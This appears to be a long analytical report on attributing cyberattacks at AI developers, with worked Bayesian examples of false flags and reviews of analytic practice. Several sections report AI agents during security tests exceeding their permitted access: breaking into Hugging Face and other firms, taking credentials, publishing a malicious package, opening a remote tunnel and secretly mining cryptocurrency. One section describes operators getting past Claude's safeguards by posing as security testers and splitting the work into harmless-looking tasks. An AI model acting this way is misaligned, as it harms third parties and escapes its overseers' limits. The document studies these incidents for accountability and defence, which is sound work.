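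Hugging Face did not blame a state. The day before OpenAI's admission, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also described the intruder only as an autonomous agent system. Hugging Face had said what it didn't know, which probably helped because reporters had no tentative accusation to repeat.

The investigation could have produced a false clue. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell an attack from a response to one (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Beijing-based Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. An outside investigator arriving that week without a proper briefing would have found a Chinese model on the victim's network, processing the attacker's commands and the stolen credentials. There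 is no sign that anyone was misled by this, but investigators need a record of what the defenders installed as well as what the intruder did.

### The matches that joined the two investigations

When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, because its own investigation had shown that an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. Both companies had found the same account at a third company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. The agents had been using this account to store stolen credentials and other files. It belonged to a user whose login details were exposed on the internet.

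The table shows what Hugging Face could have learned from each of these clues and what it needed someone else to supply. The last row adds a clue from Hugging Face's own timeline.

| Clue | What Hugging Face could work out alone | What it needed from others |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials it had already replaced | An intruder had taken them | OpenAI had found the same ones in its agents' files |
| The name of an OpenAI server | OpenAI might be involved, if the name was recognisable | The intruder came from OpenAI and had not merely attacked it too |
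| The account at Organization 1 | The intruder kept files there | The account's owner was not the intruder, and OpenAI's agents had used it |
| Test answers and benchmark datasets | Someone was probably trying to pass a hacking test | Who was running the test |

Hugging Face could not have learned much about the intruder from the credentials alone, because they were its own and would have looked the same whoever had stolen them.

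The server name was a more promising clue, but it could easily have misled Hugging Face. A server's name identifies its owner only if it contains the owner's name or appears in a public record. If Hugging Face had recognised this one as OpenAI's, it would naturally have concluded that the same intruder had also attacked OpenAI, an attractive target. That would have been partly right, because OpenAI's agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports. A deceptive intruder could also have planted the name, but only after learning what OpenAI called one of its internal servers.

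The account would mainly have led Hugging Face to another victim. Organization 1 might have been able to say where the logins came from, but a hurried investigator could have accused the account's owner.

These matches are also less independent than they look. OpenAI found the credentials in files from the Organization 1 account, so two companies that had found the same account would be expected to find the same credentials. This mattered little because OpenAI could check the conclusion against records of what its agents had done, but it would have seriously weakened an outsider's case against OpenAI if that case rested on the matches alone.

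The best clue Hugging Face had on its own was probably the test answers in the agent's logs. While stopping the intrusion, it recovered some of these logs from an outside machine the agent had used as a base. Along with commands, they contained answers that a model had submitted for marking in an evaluation, which intruders rarely do. Together with the five datasets, this suggested that someone was testing an AI model on ExploitGym, and Hugging Face might have asked the benchmark's maintainers who used it.

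That could have produced a short list of developers, universities and security firms, but then one of them would have had to search its own records and report truthfully what it found. Hugging Face also published this reconstruction only after OpenAI's admission, when it already knew what the submissions were. They may have been much harder to interpret on 16 July.

### Responsible without intending it

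Even a correct attribution could have misled a government in this case. AI agents carried out the intrusion using machines that belonged to third parties. OpenAI was the organisation responsible, and no state was behind it. The statement "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" is true in a sense, but most people would take it to mean that someone at OpenAI had decided to do so.

The usual questions about who tolerated, encouraged or ordered an intrusion assume that a person wanted it to happen. OpenAI wanted its models to attack only a test. Schneier compares the case to the Morris Worm, an experimental program that also got loose, in 1988, and asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Whether or not a prosecution would succeed, he has a point that a lack of intent does not remove responsibility. Testing dangerous models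 carelessly is wrong, though it calls for a different response from espionage.

Investigators therefore also need to consider organisations whose AI agents have acted without instructions. Members of such an organisation may not know that it was involved, so they may sincerely deny an intrusion that its agent carried out. If a journalist had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it had broken into Hugging Face, it would very likely have said no.

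### Victims that noticed nothing

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

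Anthropic started its review on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. When it published its account three days later, it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face had discovered its own intrusion without knowing who was behind it, whereas here the party responsible found out first. Without the review, these incidents might never have been investigated.

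In one case, the fictional company in the test shared its name with a real one. Over four runs, the model took credentials from the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. If the company had noticed, its investigators would naturally have asked who had a reason to attack it, and would have been unlikely to guess that the model had targeted it because of its name.

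In another case, the model published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. This would have looked to the victim like a supply-chain attack on a security firm, which many analysts would associate with spies. According to Anthropic, the model had no information about the company when it published the package.

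Delangue's reasoning would not have helped these victims. Anthropic reports that its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the intrusions were not sophisticated enough to suggest a frontier lab. If a victim's defences are poor enough, an intrusion by a leading developer's agent can look like the work of a mediocre criminal.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. One of its models gained internet access during a test by Irregular and exploited a flaw in a third party's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The article also relays a report by The Information that the model altered the internal environment of the company it broke into. Two days later, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta when it had detected the activity and when it had told the affected organisation, which suggests that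 neither date was public. It is unclear whether the victim discovered the intrusion on its own.

Anthropic's and Meta's incidents both involved Irregular's test environment. If the victims had compared logs, they might have found some of the same addresses and wrongly concluded that a single group was attacking all of them. The incidents shared infrastructure, but the models came from two competing developers with no common plan.

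A state can also run such a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. If one of those actions had damaged a foreign company, competent investigators could have correctly traced it to the British government and been wrong only about the government's intent.

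### Alibaba mistakes its own agent for an intruder

The developer whose agent is responsible can also be the one that receives the security alert. This happened at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, while a team was training an AI agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on the model, says Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. These included attempts to reach other parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team "initially treated this as a conventional security incident", such as a badly configured network control or a break-in from outside.

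The alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. In one instance it had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address, and it had also diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency, although neither was part of its tasks.

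Each of these traces has a more familiar explanation. Mining suggests criminals, and an unexplained connection from a training server to an unknown address looks much like a spy's foothold. If the mining had slowed an important training run, it might have looked like sabotage. The team does not report suspecting a foreign government, but a more worried developer might have alerted its own government that morning.

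The paper's short account does not give the number of alerts or identify the owner of the outside address, so outsiders cannot check it thoroughly. Still, the method is convincing. One alert might coincide with the agent's activity by chance, but repeated coincidences are much less likely, and the logs also showed what the agent had done. The comparison takes little enough effort that any developer could make it before accusing anyone else. Hugging Face could not have made this comparison, because OpenAI held the attacking agents' records.

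### If the model had been Chinese

Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model that broke into Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company, and writes that "This would be an international crisis." He gives no argument for this claim, but it can be tested against the details of the case.

Suppose the server name in Hugging Face's records had belonged to a developer in Beijing, and everything else had happened as it did. Before anyone admitted to the intrusion, American officials would have known that the agent was highly capable, that the server was Chinese, and that the intruder had ignored everything it could sell and looked for material on hacking. These facts fit a Chinese intelligence operation quite well. The test answers would have been the main evidence against that explanation, and officials would have needed someone to explain what they were.

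If the agent had belonged to a Chinese developer, the developer could have admitted it. It would have had some reason to do so, since it could not rule out that Hugging Face would trace the agent anyway. Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face, so they know whom to contact and have an interest in staying on good terms with the company. The ROME paper is an example of a Chinese team volunteering an embarrassing story about its own agent, although that story did not involve a foreign victim.

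But the developer would first have had to discover what its agent had done. OpenAI found out only after reading about the intrusion and receiving an alert of its own. The developer would then have had to accept the consequences of admitting it. By late August OpenAI had received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A Chinese company could have expected sanctions as well, and it might have felt obliged to consult its government before confessing to an American victim. The developer seems unlikely to have admitted its role within a day of finding the link, as OpenAI did, and it might have taken months or never done so.

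If a Chinese developer had made the same admission, American officials would probably have believed that its agent was responsible, because companies rarely confess to break-ins they did not commit. They would have found it much harder to believe that the break-in was an accident. OpenAI's explanation depends largely on records that only OpenAI holds. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. A Chinese developer might not have let American reviewers see its systems, and American officials might not have trusted a review by Chinese organisations.

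Hugging Face's own evidence would have supported the accident story, since the company had recovered the test answers and knew that the intruder had accessed only five customer datasets. A determined sceptic could reply that an intelligence service might run a real test as cover for an intrusion. This would be difficult to disprove from the logs, which would look much the same in both cases.

Trust between the companies also influenced how Hugging Face judged the July intrusion. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Delangue said that he and his colleagues "strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That was about a week before Hugging Face published its detailed reconstruction. As far as anyone knows, he was right, but it is hard to imagine an American company saying the same about a Chinese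 one so soon. If even OpenAI's customer enquiry of 17 July, which seems to have been innocent, had come from Beijing, officials would have suspected that the intruder was trying to find out how much its victim knew.

Schneier is therefore probably right that the same facts would have caused far more alarm. It is less certain that the alarm would have become an international crisis. The United States has accused Chinese companies and hackers many times without causing a crisis, and Hugging Face lost little of its customers' data. The danger would have been greater if the agent had got into a training cluster and altered something, particularly if the two governments had no quick way to discuss it.

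An American model could also break into a Chinese developer's systems by accident. In the third of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company's systems, then concluded that they were real and stopped. If that company had been a Chinese AI developer, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an explanation from an American competitor that recruits staff from US intelligence.

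## Weighing the evidence and stating a probability

Once investigators have listed the suspects and examined the traces, they must decide how much each trace should count. They can use Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, which requires three numbers: the probability, before considering the trace, that the suspect was responsible; how often the trace appears when that suspect is responsible; and how often it appears when someone else is. Nobody knows these numbers well for intrusions at AI developers, so every number in the worked example below is illustrative.

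### One code mark

The rule is simplest when written in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is not.

Suppose an investigator starts with a 20 per cent probability that a rival state is responsible. This figure, called the prior, gives odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The intruder's malware contains a code mark that appears in 60 per cent of that state's intrusions and 2 per cent of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.02, or 30, so the odds rise to 7.5 and the probability to 88 per cent.

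The probability that the state did it depends on the prior as well as on how rarely other intruders leave the mark. If the prior had been 1 per cent, the same mark would have raised the probability only to about 23 per cent. The fact that only 2 per cent of other intruders leave the mark therefore does not mean there is a 98 per cent chance that the state did it.

### The limit that forging sets

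Suppose that 10 per cent of other intruders plant the mark to frame this state, and that the remaining 90 per cent leave it by accident 2 per cent of the time. The mark then appears in 11.8 per cent of intrusions by others (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02). The likelihood ratio falls from 30 to about 5.1, and the probability that this state was responsible falls from 88 to 56 per cent.

Finding a rarer mark would hardly help. If no other group ever left the mark by accident, forgers would still plant it in 10 per cent of cases, so the ratio would be 0.60 ÷ 0.10, or 6, and the probability 60 per cent. The ratio cannot exceed 0.60 divided by the forging rate, however rare accidental matches are. The header that seemed to tie Olympic Destroyer to North Korea matched no other known file, which made an accidental match unlikely but did not rule out forgery. To raise the ratio above this limit, investigators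 need a kind of evidence that fewer intruders would be willing or able to forge.

### Why a second match can lower the probability

Suppose the investigators find a second mark with the same rates. If they treat the two marks as independent and assume nobody forges them, they multiply the ratios. The combined ratio is 30 × 30, or 900, which gives a probability of over 99 per cent.

But a forger who has studied the state's malware may well copy both marks. Suppose forgers always plant both, and the marks are otherwise independent. Both then appear in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of the state's intrusions and in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.02, or just over 10 per cent, of everyone else's. The ratio is about 3.6 and the probability is about 47 per cent, lower than the 56 per cent after one mark.

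Finding the second mark lowers the probability that the state is responsible, because forgers leave both marks more consistently than the state does. Once investigators have found the first mark, the chance of finding the second is 60 per cent if the state is responsible but about 85 per cent if somebody else is. If they had looked for the second mark and not found it, the probability would have risen to about 77 per cent, because a forger would probably have included it.

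This depends on the state's marks being independent of each other. If they always appear together, perhaps because both come from the same toolkit, finding both gives a probability of about 60 per cent. The second mark then doesn't lower the probability, but the result is far below 99 per cent.

The next table repeats the calculation for other forging rates, using the same illustrative prior of 20 per cent and assuming that forgers always plant both marks.

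| Share of other intruders who forge | Highest possible ratio for one mark | Probability after one mark | Probability after both marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit from forging | 88% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 60 | 83% | 90% |
| 10% | 6 | 56% | 47% |
| 30% | 2 | 32% | 23% |

At a forging rate of 1 per cent, finding the second mark still raises the probability that the state is responsible. With these numbers, it lowers that probability once the forging rate passes about 3 per cent, because investigators who have found the first mark are then more likely to find the second if someone else is responsible than if the state is.

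The same thing can happen without deception. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculate how far to trust witnesses who all pick the same suspect from a police line-up. They use error rates from experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty person 52 per cent of the time and an innocent suspect about 13 per cent. They then add a small chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If 1 per cent of line-ups are biased and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

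Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Their model assumes that a bias affects every witness or none. In real cases, an intruder may forge some traces and leave others by accident, but investigators should still ask what single cause could have produced all the matches.

### Where the numbers could come from

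Most of the base rates needed to set a prior are in developers' private files. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes estimating how likely each state is to be behind an attack before looking at the evidence. The estimate is based on which states have the capacity and incentive to delegate attacks to hackers outside government. This may work for an attack on one country's power grid, but it would narrow the list of suspects much less for an intrusion at an AI developer, because so many states would like a leading model.

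Two officials can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same mark. With a likelihood ratio of 5.1, a prior of 5 per cent becomes 21 per cent and a prior of 50 per cent becomes 84 per cent. If they write down their priors, they can see that they disagree about the state's general behaviour rather than the malware.

The forging rate is even harder to estimate, because successful false flags are not recorded as false flags. It also differs between marks and changes over time. Once a security firm publishes a mark, anyone can copy it, so investigators should lower that mark's likelihood ratio. They can calculate the result for several plausible forging rates, as in the table, and report the range.

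### Separating the sources

Before multiplying ratios, analysts should group the evidence that a single forger, informant or mistake could have produced. A file name, a piece of code and a language setting from one program belong in one group, because the program's author could have faked all three. An intercepted phone call belongs in a separate group. Two security firms' reports belong together if both rely on the same server records.

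Rani and colleagues do not take this step in the SolarWinds case, where they call the convergence of clues pointing to Russia "a robust foundation for attribution". The conclusion may well be right, but the number of matches alone does not establish it, because someone who had studied earlier Russian campaigns could have copied the code and the methods together. The choice of targets provides better independent evidence because it is harder to fake.

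Several weak, independent clues can together be better evidence than one spectacular clue. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, compares a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten billion to ten independent pieces with a ratio of ten each. If every report is true, the two are equally strong. But even a small chance that the report of the single piece is false removes most of its value, while the ten modest pieces lose little. In another of the paper's examples, an observation's ratio drops from about 13 to about 4 if it comes from a witness who lies one time in six.

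### Comparing competing hypotheses

Many intelligence analysts learn a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, designed by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. They draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then rate how well each piece fits each explanation. They set aside evidence that fits every explanation equally well. Then they add up the conflicts under each explanation and judge the one with the fewest to be the most likely.

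When analysts suspect a false flag, the most useful part of making the table is choosing the columns. If they include a column for someone imitating the rival state, they can see that the code mark fits this explanation just as well as it fits the rival state itself, and that they need different evidence. With columns only for the rival state and ordinary criminals, the mark would seem to settle the matter, because it fits the first and conflicts with the second.

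The scoring is less helpful. It counts only conflicts, so an explanation with four strong pieces of evidence for it and one strong piece against it can rank below an explanation with almost no support and one mild conflict. A vague suspect, such as "an unknown group", tends to score well because little evidence conflicts with it. The method also has no place for a prior probability, and it counts four rows of evidence planted by one forger as four independent pieces.

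In a randomised experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts had to work out which of four tribes a fictional detainee belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each. Half had just trained in Heuer's method and had to use it, while the other half could work however they liked. Random answers would have been off by an average of 33 percentage points. The trained group's probabilities were off by 26 and the other group's by 21, a difference that could be due to chance.

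The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 177 per cent in the trained group and 154 per cent in the other. Rescaling each analyst's answers to add up to 100 cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the rescaled answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9.

Trained analysts were much better at recognising which characteristics were informative, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. The tribes differed greatly in size, and Dhami (2019) points out that the method departs from Bayes' rule when some explanations start out much more likely than others.

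The experiment was small, and the participants had worked as analysts for only 14 months on average. It was also a poor test of detecting false flags, because the analysts were told to assume that the detainee had answered truthfully. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) reports that previous evaluations had also used evidence that was assumed to be perfectly accurate. So there is little reason to trust the method's final scores, but these results don't count against listing an impostor among the suspects.

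### Probability and confidence

US intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary for reporting their conclusions. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the body that oversees the agencies. It gives each expression of likelihood a range:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
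| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the worked example, the rival state was "very likely" responsible if nobody forged the mark and "likely" responsible if 10 per cent of other intruders did. The probability fell to a "roughly even chance" once the second mark was found.

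Confidence differs from probability in that it describes how good the basis for a judgement is. Suppose excellent records show that only two groups had the stolen password, and no evidence favours either one. Analysts could then have high confidence that there is a roughly even chance the first group did it. If they instead estimate 70 per cent on the word of one untested informant, the probability is higher but their confidence should be low.

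Probability and confidence are still connected. National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, gives the example of analysts who report that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but say they have low confidence in that judgment. It calls the statement nonsensical, presumably because such poor evidence could not justify near-certainty.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An agency might therefore write: "State X was probably responsible. We have high confidence in this judgement." An official who summarises this for a minister may shorten it to "We have high confidence that State X was responsible." The minister then tells an ally that X did it. Without lying, the official has dropped "probably", which had left a 20 to 45 per cent chance that X was innocent.

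National Intelligence University reports that assessments combining likelihood and confidence confused senior officials. It also found that the agencies agreed on three levels of confidence but not on the criteria for them. All stressed source quality, but only some considered the potential for deception. Two agencies may therefore both report "high confidence" when only one has considered a false flag.

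ODNI requires analysts to describe what affects the quality of their sources, including possible deception, to assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, to say what new evidence would change their judgement. A summary is harder to distort if it includes some of this. For example, an analyst could write, "There is about a 55 per cent chance that State X was responsible and a 45 per cent chance that someone else was. If forging is more common than we assume, the chance that it was X could be as low as one in three." The analyst should also say that this is the chance that X broke in, not the chance that X was preparing sabotage.

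### The first suspect and the expected enemy

Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, but people often interpret later evidence in light of their first theory. Psychologists call one version of this "seizing and freezing", in which someone adopts an early explanation and stops reconsidering it. This tendency helps forgers, because the traces investigators find first are often the easiest to fake. In an experiment with a complex analytical task, participants' earlier beliefs significantly affected how they assessed new evidence. Heuer's method reduced this bias in non-analysts but had no effect on analysts, though the samples were small.

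When 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets compared pairs of hypotheses, about two thirds weighed the evidence both for and against, and only 19 per cent relied solely on supporting evidence. However, the researchers supplied the hypotheses, and the participants had no reason to be attached to either of them. The finding may not apply to an analyst who has already told a minister that China was responsible.

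People also tend to blame the enemy they expect. Gomez (2019), in *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations*, studied this with fictional scenarios loosely based on the dispute between China and several Southeast Asian states. Participants learned how often states in general are behind such operations. From this figure alone, a perfectly Bayesian participant would have given any one state a probability below 14.3 per cent, because it can account for only part of the total. Gomez concludes that mental shortcuts and motivated reasoning, in which people favour the conclusion that suits them, play a crucial role in such judgements. The participants stood in for the officials who make these decisions, so the experiments are better evidence that the bias exists than of its size in a government.

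A state that has broken into several AI developers deserves a higher prior than one that has never tried, so suspecting a known rival is not always a bias. But an analyst can mistakenly count the rival's reputation twice, first in the prior and again when interpreting an ambiguous trace. For example, the analyst might assume that a code mark is genuine because the rival "would do this", then use the mark as new evidence that it did. The analyst could check for this by asking a colleague who does not know the suspect's name how often other intruders leave or plant such a mark.

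### Whether training helps

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a study in which 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners judged how likely various statements were to be true. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance, it was true only 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

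They were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked about. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110 per cent instead of 100. An official who asks "Did the rival state do it?" may therefore get a higher probability for that state than one who asks "Who did it?" In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that concentrating on the nuclear explanation may have made this mistake more likely.

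A random subset of the officials spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence before they began. Their average Brier score, a measure of squared error where lower is better, was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. The reading improved their scores, but both groups still did worse than someone who answered 50 per cent to every question, who would have scored 0.250. Nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment could not show whether the gain lasted.

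These were quick answers to a survey, and analysts can do much better in their daily work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined more than 1,500 real forecasts made over about six years by Canadian analysts in a strategic intelligence unit and found them highly accurate. If anything, the forecasts were underconfident, so a general instruction to be less certain could have made them worse.

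Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found this problem. They tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. When the analysts had to give a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained a city's population, they started out overconfident and improved. When they had to say which of two cities was larger and how sure they were, they started out underconfident and became more underconfident. The course seems to have lowered their confidence in general without making them better at knowing when they were right. If the study had included only the first task, the course would have looked like a clear success. The study had no control group.

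Training for forecasters has better support. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested training against bias over four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to Friedman, forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of online training in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, did significantly better than the others. But tournament forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, which analysts attributing an intrusion may never do.

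Kelly and Mandel note that weather forecasters and experienced bridge players, who get prompt feedback, judge their own certainty very well. People who attribute intrusions may wait years to learn whether they were right, or never find out. An agency could record its analysts' probabilities and score them whenever a case is resolved. However, the resolved cases may be the easier ones, and some may have been "resolved" by repeating the analysts' original mistake.

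## Defending an attribution that others dispute

An analyst can name the right culprit, report a sensible probability and still not be believed. Doubters usually have not seen the best evidence, because it is secret, and they can often see that the accuser benefits from the accusation. An accused state will also deny responsibility, whether or not it is guilty.

### Why governments accuse, and why they wait

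Florian Egloff, a researcher at ETH Zurich, studies what happens after a government publicly blames someone for a cyberattack. One case in Egloff's *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* is the November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which came shortly before the studio was due to release a comedy that North Korea had condemned. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December, citing similarities to earlier North Korean malware and servers but publishing no specific evidence. Several well-known security researchers said they were not convinced.

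In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real IP addresses. Egloff finds that this disclosure weakened the government's case because it gave critics a specific fact they could explain in other ways. The firm Taia Global published a rival theory based on material from a Russian hacker who claimed to have worked for the Russian state. In 2018 the United States filed a detailed criminal complaint against a North Korean, but the film's director, Seth Rogen, said that year that he still did not believe North Korea had done it.

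EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the right balance* is more favourable to disclosure, arguing that a government that explains its reasoning in detail leaves less room for other explanations and lets outsiders check the work. Both views are plausible, since much depends on whether outsiders can test what the government discloses. People outside the Sony investigation could not look at the company's logs, so they had to take Comey's extra detail on trust.

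Egloff, in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, notes that governments accuse other states for different purposes in the short, medium and long term. The British government, for example, hopes that naming culprits will prepare the way for measures such as sanctions and gradually establish which behaviour states will not accept.

Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. A detailed accusation can show the intruder how it was caught, and an intelligence service may lose its source as a result. Domestic politics can also delay an announcement. The security firm CrowdStrike blamed Russian intelligence for the hack of the Democratic National Committee on 14 June 2016, but the US government waited until 7 October, largely because it did not want to seem to be interfering in an election. Russia's GRU responded to CrowdStrike within a day by inventing a lone hacker called Guccifer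 2.0, who claimed the intrusion and offered stolen documents as proof. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) concludes that more public attribution is not always better, and that a government should first consider its allies' positions, the law and the wider political situation.

Private firms fill some of the gap, but Egloff points out that they mainly see their own customers' networks, are mostly based in the West, and rarely expose Western operations. A Chinese official therefore has reason to think the public record is lopsided, even if every accusation in it is correct.

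### The campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack other organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data, doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. They attacked about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

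Anthropic's 13-page public report in November attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The report gave no reasons for the attribution, did not name the victims and included no indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained nothing defenders could act on. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but wanted to know how much the AI had really contributed. Within a day, Anthropic also had to correct its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Much of this criticism concerned the AI's abilities rather than the culprit's identity, but readers who have seen a company exaggerate one claim will also trust its attribution less.

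The grounds for blaming China came out later and in pieces. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports some of them, given by Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and were inactive during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not reveal.

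His colleague Logan Graham told Congress much the same in December, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He added that the operators took lunch breaks and that technical evidence came from the network they had used to disguise their access to Claude.

The disguised network is potentially the strongest of these clues, particularly if other investigators had already linked it to Chinese state hackers, but Anthropic has published nothing about it that outsiders could check. The working hours are weaker evidence because they are easy to fake for a few weeks. It is also unclear which holiday Anthropic meant. According to Graham, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and banned the accounts over the following ten days, which suggests that most of the activity happened in September.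 China had no public holiday that month. The operators may have been preparing for longer, or some accounts may have remained active into the October holiday, but Anthropic could easily have cleared this up by giving a date.

China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, responded the day after the announcement. He said that he was not familiar with the specifics, that the accusation was groundless and that China opposes hacking (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). The reporter who asked him had described the campaign as one against Anthropic, but the hackers had used Anthropic's product to attack others.

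Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned why Chinese state hackers would use Claude instead of a private model, when Claude's American developer was likely to catch them. She concluded that they wanted to be seen, perhaps to send the US government a message. Someone trying to frame China would also have wanted to be seen. However, many hackers use the best tool available and hope not to be caught, so the choice of Claude is weak evidence for either theory.

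Anthropic also had a political interest in the case. In the same testimony, Graham urged Congress to preserve the US lead in computing power and warned of what would happen if advanced chips reached China's government. A Chinese espionage campaign supported his argument. Sceptics will notice this interest, though it doesn't make the attribution wrong.

No government, victim or rival company appears to have published independent evidence for the attribution since then. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, treated Anthropic's account as correct in a March 2026 speech, reported in Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026). He was commenting on the published report and added no evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which sounds less certain than "high confidence" but may only be the company's standard wording.

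Based on the public evidence, a Chinese group is the most likely culprit. The evidence for state sponsorship is weaker, especially now that Anthropic has found Chinese undergraduates helping to run a large hacking operation. People with access to the private indicators may have good reason to be more confident.

### Whose addresses attacked DeepSeek

In January 2025, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek was becoming famous for its R1 model, attackers repeatedly flooded its website and other services with traffic. This kind of attack, called distributed denial-of-service (DDoS), can make a service unusable, but it is not an intrusion because the attacker does not get into the system. Some attackers also tried to guess passwords, which could have led to an intrusion.

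On 29 January Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said the attack on DeepSeek had originated in the United States (The Star, *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US*, 2025). CCTV quoted an expert as saying all the attacking addresses were American (Yeni Şafak, *Cyberattacks targeting DeepSeek originated in US, claims China's state media*, 2025). The BBC could not verify the claim.

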